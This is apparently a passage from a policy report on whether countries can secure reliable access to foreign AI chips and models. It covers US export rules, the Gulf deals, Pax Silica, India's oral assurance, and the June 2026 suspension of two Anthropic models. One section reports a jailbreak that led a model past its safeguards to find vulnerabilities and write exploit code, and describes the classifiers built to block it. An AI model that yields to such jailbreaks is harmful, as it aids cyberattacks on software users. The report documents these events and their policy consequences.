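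Belfield expects that large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent the conditions. Belfield replies that American export controls already affect the whole world and will probably continue, whereas a Secure Chips Agreement would at least give countries a way to qualify. That would be an improvement on controls with no stated way to gain an exemption. The agreement also fits the first pattern that Dennis and colleagues describe, since the supplier would be trading away a restriction it had imposed.

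The proposals differ in the hierarchy they would create. Under the NPT, a country cannot join the recognised nuclear-weapon states, however well it complies. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, any certified country could in principle train frontier models, although the cost would rule out nearly all of them. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training in a joint project, which would recreate something like the NPT's fixed divide. The MIRI draft applies the same training limits to the United States and China as to everyone else but lets those two countries make most of the decisions.

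Better representation would meet part of the objection. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN review of seven international AI governance initiatives, which found that the G7 countries had joined all of them and 118 countries had joined none. But a country with a vote would still depend on suppliers unless it had its own chips, skills and model weights, which suppliers worried about proliferation least want to hand over. A country with no realistic prospect of building advanced AI may still gain by signing. The objection is stronger for a middle power with a promising industry, which would give up the chance to become a supplier.

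### What governments have promised so far

None of the main diplomatic initiatives of 2025 and 2026 appears to contain a binding promise of access to AI. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common risk limits. The call offers no access in exchange for these fairly weak safeguards. The United States and China did not sign. The companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which could in principle guarantee access to their own models.

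Britain intends to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a Manchester Compact. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Negotiators could put a clause on access under beneficial use, which for now is only a topic.

So far, the UN process has produced forums for discussion. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members agreed to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Dennis and colleagues suggest using it to negotiate benefit sharing, though they worry that the UN moves too slowly for AI. *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (Al Jazeera, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called in November 2026 for a global framework within a year. He wanted it to manage AI's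 risks under independent oversight, which again concerns the safeguards.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 names shared benefits as a fundamental principle and, according to Dennis and colleagues, includes support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries and access to AI products and services. But it is a statement of principles, so a country that received nothing could not enforce it. The United States made a more definite offer in 2024, when its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million for training and wider access. This pledge was aid and created no continuing duty to supply access.

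*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends "controlled cross-border flows" of computing power, algorithms, data and applications to help developing countries catch up. It also proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. For technology transfer, it points to the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, which requires developed countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries. The requirement is a useful precedent for AI because it takes account of private ownership, although it sets no amount and companies need not take up the incentives.

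*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest call for an access guarantee. It asks the G7 to establish "enforceable guarantees" of safe and durable access to computing power, data, models and platforms. The researchers wrote it for the T7, a network of think tanks that advises the G7. Since the G7 includes the United States but not China, its members could guarantee access to American frontier models but not to Chinese ones.

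## Chip and AI access deals between governments

Since 2024 the United States has let several countries buy large numbers of advanced AI chips in return for security measures, investment and reduced ties to China. The recipients' obligations are often quite specific, but no public text from these deals appears to oblige the United States to keep supplying chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most systematic offer was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions for some buyers and quotas for others. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork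 for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains the rule's three tiers.

| | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the UK | Almost no restrictions | Almost no restrictions |
| Tier 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore, the Gulf states and some EU members | About 50,000 per country for 2025 to 2027 | Refusal by default, though American and allied companies could store them there securely |
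| Tier 3 | China, Russia, Iran and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Refusal by default | Refusal by default |

Tier 2 countries had several ways to get more chips. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the quota. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double its quota to 100,000 by signing an arrangement that brought its export controls, clean energy and technology security into line with American policy. A trusted local company could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, outside the national quota. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the Emirati firm G42 as an example of a possible applicant.

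Such a company had to satisfy BIS about its owners, buildings, staff, supply chain and permitted uses, and then submit to audits. BIS also used the company quotas as a safeguard, setting them so that the resulting clusters would be about a year, or one generation, behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. The company quota was more than three times the largest national quota, so a country had more to gain from one company that BIS trusted than from signing an agreement with the US government.

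These terms were far more definite than Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they specified how many chips a country's companies could buy, by when and on what conditions. But the quota was only a maximum. BIS would normally approve licences below it, but Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, did not have to sell. The United States had also written the rule alone and could change it without other governments' agreement.

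The Biden White House promised the most trusted companies their status under the AI Diffusion Rule on a "global and enduring basis". On 13 May 2025, within four months of the rule's publication and two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

Commerce announced the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule only in a press release. A year later GAO, the audit office of Congress, decided that Commerce should have submitted the announcement to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS did not formally rescind most of it until 19 November 2026, so the quotas stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after the government announced their withdrawal.

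Most Tier 2 countries probably welcomed the withdrawal at first. BIS did not enforce the worldwide licence requirement outside a few groups of countries that it considered risky, so Brazil or Malaysia could buy chips without a quota or a licence. But they had lost the definite terms, and the disadvantage became clear when the November rule required licences for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS cited the risk that buyers would divert chips, or the use of them, to China. The rule took effect on publication, with a conditional thirty-day allowance for shipments already on their way. A week later, The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported a halt in deliveries to South-East Asia.

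The November rule also affects chips that buyers already own. Any data centre that provides substantial computing power to Chinese companies, wherever it is located, must obtain a licence within ninety days or "face future export restrictions".

The US Commerce Department had considered more explicit terms in the meantime. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) relays an early March Reuters report on a draft rule that, for orders of 200,000 chips or more, might have required foreign governments to invest in American AI data centres or give security assurances. Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March, and an official called the discussions preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A government planning a large data centre that spring could not have known what the US would require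 in exchange for the chips.

### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates negotiated much better terms for itself than the Diffusion Rule would have given it, which were the same national quota as any other Tier 2 country. The first step was a deal between companies. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, which was moving away from Chinese suppliers under American pressure. The two companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments in what Microsoft called a first-of-its-kind binding agreement. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in May that if G42 broke its commitments, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London.

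Arbitration in a third country makes these promises somewhat enforceable, but Smith described penalties only for the recipient. G42 appears to have no comparable right to compensation if the US government refuses an export licence.

President Donald Trump announced a much larger arrangement in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, two days after his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. Press reports said the preliminary terms would allow up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips into the UAE each year until at least 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion.

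Those terms would have allowed ten times as many chips in one year as the Diffusion Rule's quota did for the whole period to 2027. G42 itself would have received about 200,000 chips in two years, fewer than the 320,000 it could have sought as a trusted company under the old rule. This comparison is rough because the rule's limits were based on processing power, and newer chips have more of it.

Saudi Arabia made its deal the same week. Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a state-owned AI company, with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000. The kingdom pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States and later raised the figure to nearly $1 trillion. The two governments signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership in November 2025. The US Commerce Department then authorised Humain and G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips,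 provided they met security and reporting requirements. That was about a third of G42's yearly share under the reported terms.

The number of chips delivered is harder to establish than the number permitted, and no public count of all deliveries under the Gulf deals appears to exist. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, in the UAE, and licences for the equivalent of another 60,400. Those chips belong to Microsoft, an American company. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes the Gulf states' November 2025 plans as a huge bet on Nvidia, which the company's troubles might now complicate.

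In July 2026 the United States gave the UAE firmer access to advanced AI chips than licences had provided. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a rule that lets Emirati government agencies and approved companies receive the chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42, its affiliate Core42, and American companies including Amazon, Apple and xAI among the beneficiaries. The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations. Other Emirati companies can apply for approval, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security will judge each application by American security and foreign policy interests.

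G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or reapply to keep their approval. This condition is unusual because it asks the UAE's leading AI firms to give up their status as Emirati companies in exchange for secure access to American chips. The change would reduce the risk that Washington treats them as foreign, but it would also put them more firmly under American law.

The exemption may not last as long as the UAE hopes. It specifies no quantity or period, and BIS issued it without advance notice or public comment, under a statute that would let it withdraw the exemption the same way. The official reasons for the exemption are only partly about safeguards. The notice praises the UAE's export controls and mentions the American export control officer stationed there, but it also cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment and the country's "key role" in the American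 and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the exemption as a reward for that help. If so, the UAE might still lose the exemption once Washington no longer needs the help, even if it keeps complying with the safeguards.

The UAE's investment also gives it little protection against a cut-off of access. The data centres it finances in the United States are under American jurisdiction, which gives the US government leverage over the UAE. American-owned data centres in the UAE protect it a little more, because their owners would lobby against a cut-off.

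Qatar's deal divides the chips in a similar way. *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a blog post by the software company iFynx, puts the allowance at up to 300,000 chips through 2028, with 100,000 for the Qatari company Qai and 200,000 for American-managed data centres. A Gulf government that signs such a deal hosts a large amount of computing power, but foreign companies control most of it.

### The exports programme and Pax Silica

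The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, promotes sales of American AI abroad. The Commerce Department invites groups of American companies to propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications. The government can help the chosen groups with loans, loan guarantees and diplomacy. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the department opened a new phase of the program and called for proposals on 16 March 2026, three days after it withdrew the draft chip rule.

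The programme makes its commitments to the sellers. A foreign buyer gets a commercial contract, and every export must still comply with American controls. A full package also puts the buyer's chips, cloud service and models under the same foreign government. The Fudan analysis describes a two-track strategy in which Washington tightens chip access while exporting American technology and security standards together. This description is fair, although a Chinese university has reasons to stress American control.

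Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, is broader and looser. Its first signatories in December 2025 included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, India in February, and the EU and several European governments in June. Members pledge to cooperate in areas from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models, to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, and to protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern", chiefly China. India Gazette's *US-India ties single-most consequential bilateral relationship* calls the group a pact for economic and military security rather than an ordinary trade agreement.

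None of those undertakings guarantees a member any supply. The EU asked for a guarantee before it joined and did not get one. Singapore, a founding signatory, was on the list of countries needing chip licences eleven months later. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* quotes A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere as saying that governments were concluding they would join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't".

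### India's assurance

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. India had joined Pax Silica four months earlier but received no exemption and apparently no warning. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the Indian government began working on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure to soften the effect of future restrictions.

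India also asked the United States for an assurance of reliable access to AI technology. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, led its delegation to the second Pax Silica summit, which opened in Washington on 25 June. In ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), Krishnan said that India had asked what the American concerns were and how the United States could be a reliable source in future. India wanted to use AI models in public services, he said, and for that "we can't have abrupt cutoffs".

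Krishnan gave two accounts of the answer that day. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) quotes the stronger one. American officials had mentioned that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and Krishnan added, "I think that was an assurance." Krishnan told ANI that the Americans had explained how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue".

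The first version protects only the access India already has, so the United States could refuse to provide the next model without breaking its promise. The second might cover new models, but only while the United States considers India a trusted partner. Neither version specifies how long the guarantee would last or what India would receive if access stopped.

The assurance was an oral understanding reached on the sidelines of a summit, and it is known from the account of the official who received it. Neither government appears to have published a text, and Krishnan did not mention one. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that the talks were too sensitive for public discussion. In ANI's *US-India AI Talks* (2026), he spoke of continuing "a gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models in a way that was safe for both countries and other trusted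 partners. His statement describes how the United States will decide on access but does not confirm a promise never to withdraw it.

The United States lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. This is weak evidence that the assurance worked, since the change was not specific to India and, according to Axios, the Commerce Department kept the power to restrict access again. The same day, Indian government sources told ANI that Washington was still working through approvals and wanted some restrictions on AI before it spread widely. They also said India was supporting its own models to gain strategic autonomy.

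India still lacked the access it most wanted, which was to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its advanced AI to find weaknesses in critical software. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that on 3 July Krishnan was negotiating entry so that India could test its public digital systems. Krishnan said that the models India already had could do 60 to 70 per cent of the work, and that testing had begun with those. The delay did not contradict the narrower assurance, because nobody had yet given India access to the programme.

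Krishnan made the oral assurance more embarrassing for Washington to break by describing it to journalists within hours, and that may have been the purpose. But India had lost its American fuel for Tarapur despite a written promise, and its decision to keep building its own models suggests that it did not put much trust in the oral one.

### China as a supplier

China's most useful offer to other countries is probably its open-weight models. Companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have released strong models under licences that typically require little more than crediting the developer. Recipients accept no inspections, so these releases are not an access-for-safeguards bargain, but they make the American bargain less attractive. The releases do not guarantee access to later models.

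China has been a much weaker supplier of chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for use in China. The UAE's reported terms allowed it more than twice that many a year. Chinese production has probably grown since, but domestic demand has too.

A country that buys Chinese chips may also endanger its access to American ones. G42 had earlier had to choose between Chinese technology and Microsoft's. In May 2025, just after BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use them. The ministry retracted the remarks a day later.

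China asks recipients mostly for political or commercial benefits. In its public proposals, it opposes technological monopolies and the use of AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Governments that join would give China diplomatic support and a larger role in setting standards. Chinese companies that build data centres or run cloud services abroad expect payment and gain long-term customers. China does not seem to have made foreign access depend on safety tests, limits on training or inspection of how recipients use the technology.

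China has not guaranteed supply either. In October 2025 Beijing announced export controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other industries need. The controls would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, but Beijing suspended them for a year after a truce with Washington. A country that switched from an American hosted service to a Chinese one would be in the same technical position, but would have to worry about a different government.

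### How the deals compare

| Deal | Legal form | Duration | What the recipient accepts | Remedy for a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | US regulation | Quotas to 2027, abandoned after four months | Security standards and audits for trusted companies; aligned policies for a double national quota | None |
| Microsoft–G42 assurances | Binding agreement between companies, with assurances to both governments | Not public | Security rules and a break with Chinese suppliers | None known for G42 |
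| UAE deal | Government framework, then a US regulation | No stated end; G42 and Core42 must become American or reapply by 6 April 2027 | Controls on diversion and matching investment in the US | A fresh application to BIS |
| Saudi deal | Partnership between governments, with export licences | Set by each licence | Security and reporting rules, alongside investment pledges | None known |
| American AI Exports Program | Commercial contracts with US government support | Set by each contract | US export controls and the seller's terms | Whatever the contract provides |
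| Pax Silica | Political declaration | Open-ended | Supply-chain cooperation and protection of technology from China | None |
| Assurance to India | Oral understanding | Not stated | Remaining a "trusted partner" | None |
| Chinese open-weight models | Public licence | Permanent for a downloaded copy | Very little | None needed for the copy; none for later models |

The exports programme is the only American arrangement in the table that might give a recipient an ordinary legal claim, and even there the contract would often excuse a seller that stopped supplying because its government ordered it to. The safeguards in these deals are meant to keep chips and computing power away from China, which is a narrower purpose than that of the safeguards in the proposed AI treaties. Apart from the Diffusion Rule's limit on cluster sizes, they do little to restrict which models recipients may train or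 to make recipients test them.

The UAE obtained the best terms. India's were the vaguest, although it is the larger market and had a good case for reliable access to public services. The UAE could offer investment in the United States, land and power for American data centres, and military help during a war. Few other recipients could offer as much. The UAE's chip exemption does not protect it from restrictions on the models that American companies run. In early July, days before the exemption took effect, the Emirati official Omran Sharaf told Axios that trusted partners should help to shape controls on frontier AI, instead of "having something that gets imposed".

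## How access to a foreign-hosted AI service can be withdrawn

A government that uses a hosted AI model depends on several foreign companies, and each has to obey at least one foreign government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter to the developer Anthropic, and within hours Anthropic disabled two models for every customer in the world. The letter's legal basis was doubtful, but customers lost the models long before any court could have considered it.

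### The path of a request

Suppose a tax official outside the United States asks an AI assistant to summarise an appeal. The assistant is probably an application a contractor built for the ministry. It adds the ministry's account key to the question and sends both over the internet, either to the model developer's platform or to a cloud company that resells the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for instance, sell access to Anthropic's Claude models. A server checks that the account is valid and may also check that the customer is in a permitted country. The model then runs on chips in a data centre, often one the developer rents, and the answer returns by the same route.

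Developers may also screen each request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of a cyberattack. If they block a request to the Fable 5 model, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A ministry can therefore lose the better model for some tasks and keep it for the rest. Anthropic concedes that the classifiers also block harmless work and have flagged more routine coding since it tightened them in June.

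| Party | How it can stop the request | Governments with power over it |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor that built the application | Close the ministry's account or change the model | Usually the ministry's own |
| Cloud company | Suspend the account or stop offering the model | Its home government, and that of the country where the data centre is |
| Model developer | Block the customer, the country or the particular request; retire the model | Its home government, and those of countries where it does business |

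An American cloud company has to follow US law even if its data centre is abroad, so hosting a ministry's AI service in the ministry's own capital does not remove Washington's power over the service. The ministry may also not know which of its services depend on a particular model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns the law firm's clients that coding tools and sales platforms may send requests to a restricted model in the background.

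The recipient's side can also stop the service. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the EU's published powers to examine models with American arrangements based on classified criteria.

### Sanctions and Microsoft's customers

Sanctions forbid companies from dealing with named people, organisations or countries. They usually apply to a customer, whereas an export control can apply to a model. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, US sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. The law behind many US sanctions exempts "informational materials", which might include an AI model's output.

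A dispute in 2025 showed how sanctions can interrupt ordinary office software. In February the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Both statements can be true, since the court could keep its service while one person lost an account. Microsoft did not make clear whether it or the court had closed Khan's account. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

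In July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara a few days later. Nayara said the suspension cut it off from its own data and from products it had paid for, and that neither American nor Indian law required it. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days, saying only that it was talking to the EU about keeping the service going. The court never ruled on whether the EU's sanctions obliged an American company to stop serving an Indian one. Nayara's account is that Microsoft acted on its own reading of the sanctions. If so, a customer can lose a service because a cautious supplier fears a penalty, even if no government has ordered a cut-off.

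That April, according to RUSI, Microsoft had tried to reassure its European customers by promising to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. The promise did not cover Nayara, which is in India, or the sanctions on one official of the International Criminal Court, which were not an order to suspend operations in Europe.

### What companies decide for themselves

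Most hosted services' terms also let the provider suspend a customer for misuse. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit had used them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said that its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. It withdrew the services from a close US ally, apparently without any government asking it to.

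Companies also refuse service to whole countries. OpenAI began blocking requests from China and other unsupported places in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional ban to any company more than half owned by entities from unsupported countries such as China, wherever the company operates. In 2024 Meta declined to give the European Union access to its models that handle images as well as text, citing uncertainty about European regulation.

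Suppliers sometimes withdraw access for purely commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a coding software company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had received less than five days' notice. A government that builds its own model with help from a foreign model could lose access in the same way if the supplier comes to see it as a competitor.

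A customer in good standing will still lose a model when its developer retires it. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users almost no notice when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and it brought the old model back for paying users within days because so many complained. Even with notice, a ministry has to test whether the replacement handles its cases in the same way.

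Finally, a developer may never offer its best model to the public. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. *US to evaluate upcoming models* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, to only 50 organisations. The White House then opposed a plan to add 70 more, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone. An access guarantee from a government would not have obliged Anthropic to share the model, and the White House would have objected if Anthropic had offered access itself.

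### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

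Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. What happened next is disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In his account, which Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) summarises, Amodei refused and the government reluctantly turned to export controls.

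Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which reached Anthropic on a Friday. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could receive either model, whether abroad or in the United States. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the government gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. At least one user who then requested Fable 5 got an error message recommending Opus 4.8. That model and Anthropic's other older models stayed available, which limited the damage.

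A US official told Axios that Amodei realised the letter would in effect take the models offline and called Lutnick back that night. Lutnick reportedly replied that this was the goal. If this account is right, the government used a rule about foreigners to withdraw a product from Americans as well.

Officials gave more than one reason for the order:

- The jailbreak itself. Sacks said it made the model usable as a cyber weapon.
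- The state of American defences. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps for a few weeks.
- China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the decision to a report that an organisation linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

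Each reason implies a different remedy. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak, but it could only wait for the government to secure its own computers. The letter did not explain the concern in detail, so Anthropic could not be sure what would satisfy the government.

Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which mainly involved asking the model to read code and fix flaws in it. The flaws Anthropic had seen were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company argued that no developer could release a new frontier model if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

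Anthropic later tested the one case in which Fable had demonstrated an exploit. All eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. This was the company's own test, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders had made a similar argument in an open letter. The government has not published its evidence. Kessler, the US export-control chief, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call".

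Some critics suspected that the June order stemmed from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after it refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, but Sacks denied any connection. Two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, which suggests that the security concern was not confined to Anthropic. Unlike the order to Anthropic, which covered a model already in use, this was a request and concerned an unreleased model.

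### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told Congress that it also did not need review by the State, Defense and Energy departments, as a licence application does. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

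The letter also relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign. A company may therefore need an export licence to show a controlled design to a foreign engineer in its own office.

It is much less clear that letting somebody use a model releases any technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might be controlling. The first is the model's weights, which fit the law best. Users of a hosted service never receive the weights, however, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. The second is particular answers, which might count as technology if they contained information necessary to build or use something already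 controlled, such as tools for cyberattacks. The third is any use of the model at all, which the letter appears to cover and which is the hardest to justify.

Commerce's past practice also weakens the government's case. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. Commerce still has the opinions on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if it already had that power. One of the two provisions the letter cited concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, so it does little to explain a ban on Canadians.

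The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this to its models. If heavy use can transfer much of a model's ability, access begins to resemble a release. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to software. The deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct their source code. This seems to be a correct reading of the existing rules, though distillation may well justify new ones.

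An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later. Even a successful lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the suspension, so the weakness of the legal case for the order should give a foreign ministry little reassurance.

### Exemptions and the return of the models

Britain lobbied for an exemption the weekend after the order. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites a Telegraph report in which a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one. The remark was anonymous and was not a formal refusal, but no ally appears to have received an exemption. Officials indicated they were more likely to lift the order for everyone than for individual countries, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

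The Next Web also says that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work. The model had been public for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it heavily. An order against a model in use for a year would do far more harm.

The EU lost access too, including its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) notes that the EU had to negotiate with the White House rather than the company that makes the models. Trump met the other G7 leaders in France a few days after the order, with Amodei and other AI executives present, but RUSI reports that the European leaders and the companies did not discuss it there.

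Mythos 5, the less restricted model, returned first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the model's licence requirement. The partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable despite its stronger safeguards, presumably because the government could vet 100 organisations but not the general public.

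Anthropic had meanwhile sent engineers to Washington. The US official who spoke to Axios said the first changes did not satisfy the National Security Agency or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. The company then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, writing that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the order. Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos 5 still had to wait while Anthropic coordinated with the government.

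As part of the settlement, Anthropic offered the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research. In its announcement, Anthropic did not promise foreign customers notice or compensation if access is withdrawn again. India received an oral assurance the same week, the closest any foreign customer came to such a promise.

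### The US framework for early access

The United States already had a voluntary process for testing new models. CAISI had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dating from 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. An executive order of 2 June then called for a broader framework. Under it, developers can give the government access to an advanced model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. Classified tests determine whether a model's cyber abilities bring it within the framework.

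Foreign governments know little about how the White House's AI framework applies to them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that only participating companies will see the details, and that it is unclear whether any foreign government can be a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment on this, and Britain did not reply.

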